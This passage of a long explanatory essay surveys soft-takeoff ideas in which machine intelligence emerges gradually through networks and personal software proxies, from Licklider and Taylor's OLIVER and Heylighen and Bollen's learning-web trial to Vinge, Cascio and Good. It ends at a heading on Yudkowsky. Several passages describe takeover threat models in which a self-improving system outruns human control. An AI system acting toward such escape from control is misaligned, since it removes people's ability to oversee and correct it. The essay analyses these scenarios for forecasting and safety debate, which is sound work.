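# Soft takeoff through networks and digital proxies: the idea that machine intelligence emerges gradually

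## What soft takeoff means, and what is claimed for networks and digital proxies

Soft takeoff is the hypothesis that artificial intelligence will pass from roughly human ability to far beyond it over years or decades, with no single event marking its arrival. One version places the growing intelligence in computer networks, which include the machines, what people write and record on them, and the software that acts for people when they search, shop or answer messages. Software that represents a particular person is called a digital proxy. On this view, people hand one task after another to a network that keeps improving, and eventually the network as a whole outperforms any human organisation.

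The idea has no canonical text. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge came close in an interview with Richard Marshall for the magazine 3:AM, where he listed five routes to superhuman intelligence. On one, which he named the Internet trajectory, humanity and the Internet's nonhuman resources together become a superhuman being. He thought this "a plausible soft takeoff". The futurist Jamais Cascio described the personal stand-ins in a 2007 talk that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) put online. He imagined a wearable assistant that files its owner's memories and, to do that well, learns to imitate the owner's way of thinking until it becomes a "virtual shadow". Vinge's description includes no such stand-ins, and Cascio did not claim that the shadows would add up to one mind. Anyone arguing for the combined idea has to assemble it from parts like these. The term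 "digital proxy" only describes one of the parts and can't be attributed to a particular author.

### Where a takeoff begins and ends

The wiki entry *AI Takeoff* on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate took place, defines takeoff as the process in which an artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes from some threshold, often "human-level", to being superintelligent and able to control the fate of civilisation. This definition is clear only if both the starting threshold and the end state are clearly specified.

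*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses "AGI" for a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. According to the report, present models already beat people at many things while failing at others, so the first AGI will be superhuman in some areas as soon as it qualifies. The threshold for superintelligence is much higher. Such a system reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and works perhaps ten times faster. These hypothetical experts are limited to the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could, in principle, build a superintelligence to solve the problem, and no machine could meet the definition.

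Other writers define the start and end of a takeoff differently. For the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* established much of the vocabulary, takeoff starts at roughly human level and ends when a machine's intelligence vastly exceeds that of all humanity combined. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, argued that the more important period is earlier, when AI is already having a huge impact but has not yet reached human level. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, his summary of that work, places the start at the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. Davidson's takeoff therefore ends about where Bostrom's begins, so two people could agree on everything that happened in the coming decade and still disagree about whether there had been a takeoff.

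Ajeya Cotra, in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, points out an effect of this looseness. Forecasters who expect AGI within a year or two tend to have a mild version in mind, one that is further from superintelligence, so their forecasts exaggerate the length of the takeoff. Part of the apparent support for a soft takeoff may come only from measuring it from this earlier point.

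*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that makes plans to achieve goals, carries out tasks of many steps with uncertain outcomes, and interacts with its environment, with little or no human oversight. Interaction includes creating files, taking actions on the web, and delegating work to other agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent as a general-purpose model, a set of tools such as a memory and a web browser, and the code that joins them, called scaffolding. Agents that delegate to each other form a multi-agent system, and it then becomes reasonable to ask whether the ability lies in any one of them.

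### Vinge's soft and hard takeoff

Vinge (2005) gave "soft" and "hard" takeoff fairly definite meanings in a talk at the Accelerating Change conference. A soft takeoff takes years, and people may disagree about exactly when it begins and ends. A hard takeoff happens very quickly, perhaps in less than 100 hours, and without obvious precursors. Vinge thought a hard takeoff was not far-fetched and would be very bad, because it would begin more like a natural disaster than a social change, with about as much warning as an avalanche, and would leave little room for rational planning. He saw many reasons for hope in a soft takeoff.

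Vinge's two categories, under 100 hours and a matter of years, leave out transitions of, say, eight months, and later writers have filled the gap inconsistently. Bostrom divides takeoffs into fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries), so a six-year takeoff is soft for Vinge but only moderate for Bostrom. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, classes "months or years" as slow, while Cotra describes superhuman AI "within months" as the classic fast view. The most workable convention counts hours to months as hard and years or decades as soft. It keeps Vinge's intuition that the difference is whether institutions have time to react.

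### Duration, continuity and location

Vinge's definitions also combine properties that can occur separately. His hard takeoff is both short and unannounced. In the wider debate, "hard" also came to imply that the whole takeoff happens inside one machine. Matthew Barnett collected about a dozen competing definitions in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* because he kept meeting people using the same words for different things. Most of the confusion goes away if one asks separately how long the takeoff lasts, whether capability jumps or rises smoothly, and whether it happens in one system or in many.

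A takeoff can be smooth and still very hard, meaning fast. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the history of technological jumps, calls an advance discontinuous when it pushes some measure of progress well above its past trend, and she measures the jump by how many years of earlier progress would have produced the same gain. A capability that doubles every week never leaves its own trend, so it shows no jump on Grace's test, yet it grows about a thousandfold in ten weeks. The LessWrong writer Raemon, in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, weakly expects smooth takeoffs to be quicker on average. If AI improves steadily, people use it for AI research early, and each gain helps produce the next, whereas a sharp takeoff implies that AI contributed little to its own development until near the end.

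The reverse combination, a discontinuity within a slow takeoff, is less familiar but just as coherent. Suppose a measure of machine reasoning rises by one point a year, a new training method adds fifteen points in a single release, and the measure then resumes its earlier pace for another forty years before machines are far above people. The release is a discontinuity of fifteen years in Grace's units, but the takeoff is still slow.

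The economist Robin Hanson describes a takeoff that is spread across the whole economy but still fast. He expects no single project to outstrip the rest of the world, which has led people to class his view as "slow takeoff". Barnett calls that inaccurate. In the future Hanson describes, software copies of human brains enter the economy in great numbers and output doubles within months.

A weakness of Grace's test is that whether progress is "on trend" depends on which trend one extends. Growth was much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so a forecaster who extrapolated from 1700–1800 would have missed the industrial revolution, while one who saw history as a series of ever faster growth modes might not have been surprised. A takeoff can likewise look continuous against one baseline and discontinuous against another, and the choice of baseline is partly a matter of judgement.

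The location of the intelligence is also hard to define. CeSIA lists homogeneity, meaning how alike the advanced systems are, alongside speed, continuity and the concentration of power. Ten million agents that all run the same model from the same company are many running programs but have one design and one owner, and a flaw in the model would be present in all of them. Genewein and colleagues accept that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of instances, and they set their bar high partly to avoid having to say where an individual ends and a collective begins. The network hypothesis claims that the intelligence is spread out, so its defenders need to say what would count as spread out.

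### The rival picture

The opposing view is a discrete takeoff, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called "foom". One system becomes good enough at AI research to improve its own design. The improved version is better at research, finds further improvements, and soon becomes so competent that the rest of the world can no longer control it. Other projects, and any network they form, don't have time to catch up. Recursive self-improvement was Yudkowsky's original mechanism, though he later suggested that a sudden local jump did not require it. The engineer Eric Drexler treats self-improvement as a scale. At one end the entire world works to improve a system, as it already does with technology in general, and at the other a single system improves only itself with almost no outside help. Foom lies near the second end and the network hypothesis near the first, so evidence about where AI research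 gets its gains bears on both. Foom has its roots in a 1965 argument by the mathematician I. J. Good that a machine able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion, though researchers still dispute whether that would mean a sudden jump.

### Proxies that model a person and proxies that act for one

"Digital proxy" covers two easily confused kinds of software. One kind models a person, predicting what she would say, choose or remember. Examples are Cascio's virtual shadow and the digital twin in the current sense, a program that answers a questionnaire as a given individual would. The other kind acts for a person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of Manus, an agent that searches the web, writes software and makes purchases online on its user's instructions.

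An agent that acts for a person can exist without a model that predicts what she would say or do, and vice versa. An agent that buys a rail ticket needs a destination, a date and a budget, but no model of how the traveller votes. A model that predicts her vote correctly may have no power to act in the world. Researchers test a model of a person by comparing its predictions with what the person really says, and they test an agent by checking whether it did what its user wanted. The consequences of failure also differ, since a wrong prediction misleads whoever relies on it, while a wrong action may already have spent the user's money. An assistant that negotiates or decides without asking first combines the two, because it must act and also guess what its user would have accepted. Success with one kind is little evidence of success with the other, and success at both at once is a stronger result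 than either.

### Three claims and what would count against each

The network hypothesis combines three claims: the intelligence belongs to a network rather than to any one machine, digital proxies supply much of its knowledge and aims, and no single date marks its arrival. These claims are logically independent. If a few companies kept releasing steadily better single models until those models were far beyond human ability, the intelligence would arrive gradually but would not belong to a network. A network could also stay mediocre for years and then cross some threshold in a week, in which case its arrival would have a clear date.

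According to the claim about networks, a group of systems can do things its best member cannot. A single model that matched the group across a broad range of tasks, using the same total computing power, would be evidence against this. The computing power must be equal because a hundred agents may beat one only by using a hundred times as much of it. The range of tasks matters because splitting up work is bound to help where a problem divides into independent parts, and the interesting cases are those where each step depends on the last. Genewein and colleagues, who treat the formation of "group agents" as one of four routes to superintelligence, say it is still unclear for which problems groups outdo their members, and whether adding agents uses computing power more or less efficiently than making one model larger. They also expect big groups to face growing coordination overhead.

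Vinge's version, in which people are part of the superhuman being, needs a different test, and the same report contains the basis for one. The report considers, but sets aside, a definition of superintelligence as a system that performs about equally well alone and together with a large group of humans. Vinge's version would be refuted if taking the people out left performance almost unchanged, because the intelligence would then belong to the machines rather than to humanity plus the Internet.

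The claim about proxies has two parts, and either could be wrong without the other. The part about knowledge would be undermined if systems reached the same capabilities from pooled text, simulations and self-generated data, and gained nothing further from models of particular individuals. The fact that large models learn from what people have put on the web is not enough to support it, because a billion pages mixed together do not represent anyone in particular. Genewein and colleagues also describe internet-scale data as close to exhaustion, and leave open whether synthetic data, or data from interaction with simulators and the real world, can replace it. Proxies would matter less as a source of knowledge if simulators turn out to be enough, and more if systems turn out to lack detailed knowledge of how particular people decide.

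On aims, the claim fails if agents that supposedly represent millions of different people mostly pursue what their developers trained into them. Cascio's own IEET talk supports this possibility. He argued that code always reflects its creators' choices, biases and desires, often without the creators noticing, and that the first generation of machine minds would inherit them. If only a few developers made the proxies, the network could have few distinct aims even with many users.

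The claim that no single date marks the arrival of AGI is the one most likely to be true for a trivial reason. People disagree about what AGI means, so they would disagree about when it arrived even if every measure jumped on the same day. A version worth testing is that no single release or experiment moves several independent indicators at once by the equivalent of many years of earlier progress. Grace's unit suits this test, provided that researchers choose the indicators and the baseline beforehand. A jump of ten or twenty years across most of the indicators in one month would refute the claim, even if people still disagreed about the definition of AGI.

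Genewein and colleagues also doubt that there will be a single moment of transition. They suggest that if AI progress keeps accelerating after human-level AGI, a series of transformations across science and technology is probably a better picture than one large step. But these transformations wouldn't necessarily be years apart, so their argument gives little reason to expect a slow transition.

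## 1968 to the 2010s: the first proposals for software stand-ins and a learning web

### OLIVER

Before the Internet existed, engineers imagined software that would learn its owner's habits and act for him. In the spring of 1968, the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) was still planning a network of 14 computers. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist at MIT, and Robert Taylor, who directed ARPA's computing office, described what people might do with such networks in *The Computer as a Communication Device* (1968). They imagined that every user would have an OLIVER, an "on-line interactive vicarious expediter and responder", named after the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge, who had the idea first.

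An OLIVER was to be a set of programs and data in the network. At its owner's command, it would take notes on what he did, what he read, what he bought and where he bought it. It would store who his friends and mere acquaintances were, whose opinion he valued, whose requests came first, and who could open which of his files, along with his employer's rules on proprietary information and the government's rules on classified documents. It would use this information to handle the many small matters that did not need his personal attention and to shield him from a demanding world. Part of the code would be the same in every OLIVER. The owner or a programmer would write other parts specially, and the program would develop quirks by learning from its experience in his service.

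OLIVER was meant to both model a person and act for him, the two functions of a digital proxy. Licklider and Taylor were quite specific about what it would know, but they didn't explain how it would learn this. For example, they proposed no method for learning someone's values from a record of his purchases. They admitted that no OLIVER yet existed.

Licklider and Taylor expected nearly everyone who worked with information, including secretaries, to have an OLIVER, and they expected a large part of each person's dealings with others online to pass through it. They thought the gain would come from the people, and did not describe OLIVERs bargaining or conferring among themselves or predict that a great many of them would add up to a mind. In their account, two people communicate by comparing their mental models of a thing and bringing them closer together. A computer helps by putting the models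 on a screen where everyone can inspect and change them. For most hard problems, they thought, only a few people can contribute much. Those people quarrel over the top jobs if one employer gathers them in a building, but they may need a year to do a week's communicating if they stay apart. A network would keep them in touch without moving them. Licklider and Taylor also suggested that many interacting minds could produce new rules for solving problems, as well as solutions.

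"The Computer as a Communication Device" (1968), by J.C.R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, describes one project meeting they attended, organised by Doug Engelbart of the Stanford Research Institute. Participants sat around shared monitors. Each speaker displayed his own files, and anyone at the table could use a mouse to move a pointer visible to everyone. Licklider and Taylor judged that the group did in two days what might normally have taken a week. This is an early claim about collective intelligence, but the evidence for it is thin. Nobody ran the same meeting without the computer, and the people in the room were enthusiasts, some of them, Licklider and Taylor admitted, "to the point of religious zeal".

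They were cautious about timing, suggesting that operational networks might reach critical size in as little as six years if everyone joined in. They estimated the cost at about $16 per user per hour and expected the computing portion to fall quickly, because the price of processing was halving every two years or faster. They thought the benefit to society would depend on whether being online became a right or a privilege, since a network open only to a favoured few would widen the gap in intellectual opportunity. They also forecast, perhaps not entirely seriously, that unemployment would vanish because the whole population would be busy debugging.

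### Vinge's networks that might wake up

Licklider and Taylor left the thinking to people, but Vinge suggested that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which he wrote for a NASA-sponsored symposium, lists this as one of four ways technology might produce an intellect greater than ours. Computers might also become superhumanly intelligent by themselves, a person and a computer might become so closely linked that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. Vinge said he would be surprised if such an intellect appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

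His case for the network rested partly on the broad idea that people become, in some sense, more intelligent than they naturally are whenever they get better at finding information and passing it on. He thought building on human intelligence should be easier than working out what a mind is and then constructing one, because the human brain had already evolved solutions to the hardest design problems. He also noted that connections, bandwidth, archives and processor speeds were all growing together, with nobody in charge. He compared the result to the biologist Lynn Margulis's picture of the biosphere as a data processor, but a million times faster and with millions of humans as its intelligent agents. Of the projects he recommended, he thought using the Internet as a combined human and machine tool was progressing fastest, and he said it might bring about the Singularity before anything else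 did.

Vinge's contemporary evidence was USENET, a system of discussion groups that ran across the early Internet. He thought computer systems would have collapsed under their own complexity without the "group mind" that system administrators could consult there. USENET is a fair example of a group that knew more than any of its members, but much weaker evidence for an entity about to wake up, because some people were asking questions and other people were answering them.

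In his 1993 essay, Vinge expected the Singularity to arrive faster than any earlier technical revolution, whether through networks or another route, and probably through an event that surprised even the researchers who caused it. He wrote that if networking had spread into enough everyday devices by then, it might seem as if our artefacts as a whole had suddenly woken. People who cite the essay as an early statement of soft takeoff are attributing to it a view he held only later.

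Vinge's description of the human part changed too. In 1993 he treated the users as part of the entity. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he asked what would happen if the Internet itself attained "unquestioned life and intelligence". In his interview with Marshall, after IBM's Watson computer won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, he included people again. He named five trajectories in that interview: artificial intelligence, intelligence amplification, biomedical improvement, the Internet, and Digital Gaia. Digital Gaia was new to the list, though he had touched on the possibility in 1993. In it, the microprocessors embedded in ordinary objects form a network that becomes a superhuman being, and he mentioned no human participants.

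Vinge told Marshall that he expected all the trajectories to mix. Only the Internet trajectory struck him as a plausible soft takeoff. The others might be hard or soft, perhaps depending on whether there was a military arms race. In support, he said that people would be able to guide the trajectories in which they took part. This does not explain why a network of people and machines should improve slowly, and he gave no separate argument about speed.

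He returned to the subject in a 2012 talk on group minds at Singularity University, a Californian institute that teaches courses on new technology. By then he thought the combination of computer networks and humanity was the path most obviously succeeding, and he identified it with social networks. He proposed classifying group minds as a zoologist might classify animals, by how many members they had (from two to seven billion), how long they lasted, how quickly they reacted, why people joined, and who governed them (most often a company). They would also be vulnerable to threats such as hijacking, infiltration and misinformation. Wikipedia especially impressed him, since ten years earlier he would probably have expected vandals to cripple it.

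Under this scheme, a group mind is any group with enough computer support, so two people sharing a document might qualify. This version of the idea was easier to defend but much less dramatic than an entity that wakes up. Vinge still made the bold forecast that the public, supported by real-time computing, would be the most powerful intellectual player from 2013 to 2019, though he did not say how to measure that.

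### The global brain

By the 1990s, the comparison between communication networks and nervous systems was familiar, and some writers called the worldwide computer network a global brain. In *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain*, an essay published by the German outlet Heise, Francis Heylighen, a researcher at the Free University of Brussels, complained that none of the writers he had read explained clearly how the network would learn, think, solve problems or discover new concepts.

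Heylighen and his colleague Johan Bollen tried to supply the missing mechanisms in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain* (1996). They likened the Web of the time to a huge external memory, in which documents pointed to related documents much as one idea brings up another. But people had to add every link by hand, and nobody could survey millions of pages, so the result was a labyrinth. They thought the Web could advance from there through three levels, which they called learning, thinking and metarationality.

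At the learning level, links would grow stronger when people used them and weaker, relative to the rest, when they did not. At the thinking level, programs would search the strengthened web by a method called spreading activation. A query gives some starting documents a numerical activation in proportion to their estimated relevance. Each document passes activation on through its links, more through the stronger ones, and adds up the activation it receives. The process repeats until it produces a satisfactory answer or the activation becomes too small to matter.

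Their example is a dog that keeps licking a mirror. If vets had described a mirror-licking syndrome, a keyword search would find it. If the only useful article were about animals that like to touch glass, the same search would miss it, because none of the three words match. But activation would spread from "dog" to "animal", from "mirror" to "glass" and from "licking" to "touching", and the article containing all three would rank first.

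Heylighen and Bollen wanted travelling software agents to do this work. Each agent would carry a weighted list of keywords representing its user's interests. Where the path forked, the agent would split into copies and divide its activation among them. For example, an agent with an activation of 1 that reached two links of strength 3 and 1 might send a copy with 0.75 down the stronger link and a copy with 0.25 down the weaker one. A cut-off would stop the copies from multiplying like a virus. The agent could also adjust the list by monitoring its user, for instance adding "pet" if the word appeared in many of the documents the user opened.

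Of these early proposals, this one comes closest to the idea of a network that grows intelligent through people's digital proxies. Each agent represents one person, and the Web strengthens links based on the documents the agent collects. Those links then guide other people's agents, so the agents learn from one another without direct contact. But the agent's weighted list of keywords holds much less information about a person than OLIVER was supposed to have.

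Metarationality meant that the Web would form new concepts and rules for itself. If an exhaustive search showed that most dogs recorded as licking mirrors also had a certain nervous disease, the Web might infer that the licking was a symptom, even though nobody had entered that rule. Heylighen and Bollen named several techniques that could contribute, including statistical analysis and genetic algorithms, but conceded that nobody had yet integrated them.

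People would also become nodes. When the Web detected a gap or contradiction in its contents, it would send a question to the person most likely to know the answer. Heylighen and Bollen suggested that users might have to answer questions in return for getting answers to their own. They imagined that neural implants would eventually let a thought pass from one user to the Web, on to another user and back again. They called the outcome a super-brain.

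### How the learning web worked

The learning level was the one they opened to the public. In *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, Bollen and Heylighen (1996) describe a network of 150 pages, each showing one common English noun, in which visitors' clicks determined how the pages linked to each other. A visitor saw a word with ten others listed below it, chose the one most closely associated with it, went to that word's page, and chose again. Another link showed the next ten words. The program stored a strength for the link from every word to every other, about 22,500 numbers in all, and listed the strongest links first. The strengths started as small random values, so the lists made no sense at first.

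After each click the program applied fixed rewards, following these rules:

- *Frequency.* When a visitor goes from A to B, the link from A to B gains 1.
- *Transitivity.* When a visitor goes from A to B and then to C, the link from A to C gains 0.5.
- *Symmetry.* When a visitor goes from A to B, the link from B back to A gains 0.3.

The frequency rule is a version of Hebb's rule from psychology, which says that a connection between two nodes grows when both are active at about the same time. By itself it could only strengthen links that visitors could already see and choose. Transitivity and symmetry introduce links that nobody has chosen, and later visitors then follow or ignore them. Bollen and Heylighen compared this to variation and selection in evolution. Transitivity adds less to a link's strength than a real click does, because the link it suggests can be wrong. *A connectionist system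 to restructure hypertext networks into valid user models*, their later and fuller account, gives the example of a visitor who goes from cat to milk and from milk to cheese, even though cheese is not a good association for cat. They gave symmetry even less weight, as a rough estimate of its relevance, and did not think the exact values mattered much.

The 1996 paper illustrates the rules with a visitor who goes from "dog" to "cat" and then to "mouse". With invented starting strengths, all below 0.1, the numbers change as follows.

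| Link | Start | After dog → cat | After cat → mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog → cat | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| cat → dog | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| cat → mouse | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| mouse → cat | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| dog → mouse | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| mouse → dog | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Two clicks have changed five links. On the page for "dog", "mouse" now ranks second, below "cat", although nobody has gone directly from one to the other. If the next visitor to "dog" picks "mouse", that link rises to 1.53 and takes first place. If visitors keep passing it over, it stays at 0.53 while the links they choose overtake it, and it eventually drops out of the visible ten. The link from "mouse" to "dog" has gained nothing, because the symmetry rule strengthens only the reverse of a link that someone has followed.

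Together the rules can also connect two words that only share a link to a third. Suppose visitors often go from "dog" to "pet". Symmetry gradually moves "dog" up the list on the page for "pet". A visitor who arrives there from "cat" may now choose "dog", and transitivity then creates a direct link from "cat" to "dog".

The rewards stay the same size, but they have less effect as the words on a list grow stronger. A single bonus of 0.5 can put a new word near the top of an untouched list. Once the tenth word on a list has reached a strength of 20, a new word needs about forty such bonuses to appear at all. The network therefore learns quickly at first and then changes little.

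### What the trial found

According to Principia Cybernetica Web, the website of a research project to which both men belonged, the experiment ran twice in 1995, for a few weeks each time. The first run used frequency and transitivity, and the second added symmetry. Bollen and Heylighen reported more than 600 participants in each run, a figure they inferred from server traffic. They later reported 4,600 requests for the first run and at least 6,000 for the second, with about ten links followed per session, and assumed that most people came only once. Those figures suggest that the first run had closer to 460 visitors than 600.

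Both networks took on a recognisable structure after about 2,500 clicks, or some 17 for each word. At first, table, order, figure and party headed the list for "mind". After 600 clicks across the whole network, thought, idea and research headed it. By 4,200 clicks thought and idea still led, knowledge had risen to third, and table and party had long since dropped off. In the second run, at least six of the 20 strongest links had received their first rewards from transitivity or symmetry, so those two rules introduced connections that visitors then confirmed.

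A cluster analysis of the second network found nine groups of closely linked words. One contained age, time, century, day, evening, moment, period, week and year, and another contained authority, control, power and influence. The groups are sensible, even though no rule referred to groups. However, the researchers supplied the labels, and the nine groups contain only 83 of the 150 words. About a third of the grouped words fell into one group about thinking and knowledge.

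That cluster also caused the main defect. Words with many incoming links attracted more visitors, whose clicks strengthened those links further. In the first run, almost every path ended up among the same few dozen words, wherever it started, and words outside the cluster had little chance to develop good links. Bollen and Heylighen called this the attractor effect. Symmetry weakened it in the second run, because every strong link into the cluster now produced a weaker link back out.

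It is harder to say how far the final networks reflected what people think and how far they reflected chance. People tend to click the item at the top of a list, and a click keeps it there, so an early accident could have become permanent. Bollen and Heylighen checked for this by comparing the two runs. The clusters overlapped by 76%, and the strengths of corresponding links correlated at 0.58, rising to 0.63 once they added symmetrical links to the first network. A correlation of 0.58 means that the two runs shared about a third of the variation in link strength, which is clearly more than chance would give but far from a close match. The researchers said that two runs were not an adequate sample.

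They had no independent measurement of their visitors' associations either, so they could not check the network against them. Instead they wrote a simulated visitor with a known map of associations and had it train 20 fresh networks, with 3,000 clicks each. In the later account, the trained networks had an average correlation of 0.79 with one another and 0.82 with the map. The map came from the results of the 1995 runs. Bollen and Heylighen acknowledged that this looks circular but replied that any well-structured map would have served. That is a fair reply if the test is only meant to show that the rules can recover a map from clicks. The test does not show whether the 1995 networks had captured the associations of the people who trained them.

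### Goertzel's WorldWideBrain

Unlike Heylighen and Bollen, who looked for the intelligence in the links, the American mathematician Ben Goertzel looked for it in the agents that would use them. According to Heylighen's summary in the Heise essay, Goertzel proposed in 1996 to use the Web for what he called a WorldWideBrain, a massively parallel intelligence spread around the world. It would consist of the structures and activity that emerged from a community of intelligent web agents, and no single agent would contain the mind.

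The plan assumes that its building blocks are already intelligent, but the agents Heylighen and Bollen described in the same year were small scripts that scored documents by keyword. If someone had built agents clever enough to form such a community, much of the work would already have been done, and it would be unclear how much the community added. Heylighen's complaint about missing mechanisms applied to this proposal as well as the others.

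### The virtual shadow and the digital twin

Cascio arrived at the idea of a personal stand-in differently, through his work with John Smart and Jerry Paffendorf on the Metaverse Roadmap, a 2007 set of scenarios for the coming decade of networked media. The roadmap classified technologies by whether they simulate a world or add to the real one, and by whether they concern the individual or his surroundings. The four combinations were virtual worlds, mirror worlds (detailed digital models of real places), augmented reality and lifelogging. In the talk on the IEET website, Cascio asked what an intelligent program would contribute to each of these futures and speculated that each might lead to a Singularity.

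Lifelogging leads to the virtual shadow. A lifelogging device records everything from where you left the car to what made your spouse laugh, and soon there is too much to look through. A useful index has to follow what matters to you, so Cascio thought the assistant would probably have to emulate its owner. He said it need not be self-aware to do this, but that it could in time lead to machines that are.

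The move from indexing to emulation is plausible up to a point. A companion could find the car from a date, a place and a transcript of the conversation, without any model of the driver's mind. To find "that thing she said that cheered me up", it would need some model of the person, though perhaps only of what he finds cheering. It would need to copy someone's whole manner of thinking only if people asked it for much more than retrieval. Cascio gave no argument for the move from emulation to self-awareness. He also described the characters in virtual worlds, the analysts in mirror worlds and the filters in augmented reality as becoming self-aware, so by his account self-awareness did not depend on copying a person. He warned his audience that scenarios are provocations and not predictions.

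In *Ready for the future?*, an interview with Metro US, Smart predicted that people would have digital twins in five years. The interview is undated, but it mentions the assistants Siri and Cortana and the film *Her*, which places it around 2014 and the predicted arrival of digital twins around 2019. Smart also expected phones that could converse like Watson by the end of the decade.

Smart's digital twin was a personal software agent that would simulate its owner's values, interests and goals, and eventually his personality, in order to serve him better. It would learn about him by scanning his email and listening to what he said. It could then screen his calls and answer simple messages while he slept. It could also find people anywhere in the world who were planning the same project as its owner and introduce them. It would boycott companies that offended his values and write to tell them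 why, and in time it would lobby for him better than he could himself. The twin resembles Licklider and Taylor's OLIVER, which was meant to help with minor matters, but it has more initiative and would also act for its owner in politics.

Smart's definition makes the forecast hard to assess. When Metro US asked whether a smartphone assistant was already a kind of digital twin, he said yes, and that a person's stored email, blog and Facebook page were too. By that standard, the prediction had come true before he made it. It was a real forecast only if a digital twin must be a program that understands its owner's values well enough to act on them unsupervised. Smart thought the technology for that was not ready, since he said that Eterni.me was a few years too early. The start-up was trying to build agents that would talk to a dead customer's family.

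### What had come of the proposals by the mid-2010s

By the 2010s, the network Licklider and Taylor had described existed on a far larger scale than 14 computers. Only parts of their OLIVER existed. Phones answered spoken questions, and email services held the records from which such a program might learn. Smart still placed a good working model of the user in the future. Cascio had given no date for his shadow's progress towards self-awareness, so his prediction could not yet be shown wrong. Vinge's 1993 forecast of superhuman intelligence had until 2030 to come true. His idea of group minds had made progress if Wikipedia counted as one, but Wikipedia had not become an intelligence in its own right.

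The learning web stayed small. Bollen and Heylighen (1994) planned to test their algorithm on nouns, then on pages of text, and finally, perhaps, to use it on their project's own website. Research continued at Brussels and at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. In *Dynamic Linking of Smart Digital Objects Based on User Navigation Patterns*, Elango, Bollen and Nelson later let 150 data objects adjust their own links as users moved among them. This extended the method from single words to data objects, but the network had no more nodes than the original. *Learning Webs*, a page on Principia Cybernetica Web last modified in December 2005, still described the extension to the whole Web as something that might one day produce a system like a global brain.

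There were technical reasons for that. When a browser requests page C, it can send C's server the address of page B, where the reader came from, which is enough for symmetry. Transitivity also requires the address of the page before B and a way for C's server to notify the server that holds that page, and the Web's protocol provided neither. Authors also write links into the text of their pages, where an outside program cannot easily add more. A promising link on the real Web may also lead to a useless page, and counting every click would strengthen that link anyway. Nouns don't have this problem because the word is the whole content. Bollen and Heylighen suggested counting a click only if the reader stayed for a while or followed another link from there.

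Critics feared that ranking links by use would reinforce conventional wisdom. Bollen and Heylighen answered that the author's own links would remain untouched, and that the readers of a specialised page are mostly specialists, who would not jump to popular subjects. That may be true of specialised pages, but their own trial had no specialists, and its traffic shifted towards a few central words.

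Both researchers had identified a deeper problem at the outset. They wrote in the 1996 paper that a brain's network steers behaviour towards goals, whereas the Web only stored information and had no way of correcting its errors. Their algorithm partly addressed error correction, since the order of the links affected what people clicked and the clicks changed the order. But the noun network still had no task to succeed or fail at, and its visitors had instructions to wander by association. Doubling the number of visitors would only have made the lists more stable.

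Reasoning was missing for a similar reason. Spreading activation can link an article on dogs that lick mirrors to one on nervous disease, but it cannot determine whether the disease causes the licking. Heylighen and Bollen promised that their agents would find the answer to practically any question whose answer already existed somewhere. They left the task of finding new answers to metarationality, the level for which they had no integrated method.

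Heylighen and Bollen saw little reason for anyone to keep knowledge from the super-brain, apart from cases such as patents and copyright, because knowledge loses nothing when people share it. But people want incompatible things, and a super-organism would have to merge all its members' values into one system. Heylighen and Bollen thought the obstacles to this were so large that no prediction was possible. In the systems that existed, people still supplied the goals. On USENET, for example, administrators with broken machines decided what to ask, other people worked out the answers, and the network carried the messages.

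## 2008 to 2023: the dispute between one sudden jump and many gradual steps

### Good's intelligence explosion

A few years before Licklider and Taylor imagined people thinking together through computers, the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that would think without people. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better one. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He believed this would more likely than not happen within the twentieth century.

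He got the date wrong, but his guess about the design still looks good. He expected a very large artificial neural network with a good command of language, which people would teach partly by reinforcement. He also expected a gradual phase first. He thought that until the machine existed, people and computers working very closely together might do the best intellectual work, and that their successes by about 1980 would attract large grants for the next stage.

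Good was partly answering engineers who saw no point in the project, such as B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that nobody needs a machine with a man's intelligence because it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomic. But if engineers could build one at all, he thought it fairly probable that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. He gave no reason for that figure. If the step from ordinary to extraordinary ability costs a hundred times as much, machines may spend many years in between, which would be a soft takeoff.

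The argument also doesn't establish how fast the explosion would happen. Chalmers's *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis that starts from Good's passage, describes the explosion as a sequence in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one. The intervals between generations would get longer if the difficulty of each new design grew faster than the designers' ability.

Another gap is that Good compared his machine with a single person, whereas entire industries design computers. One expensive machine that outthinks every engineer at a chip company might add only modestly to what thousands of them achieve together. An explosion requires assuming that the machine is cheap enough to copy, fast enough to replace the whole workforce, or so much better than the engineers that it doesn't matter how many of them there are.

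### Yudkowsky's local jump

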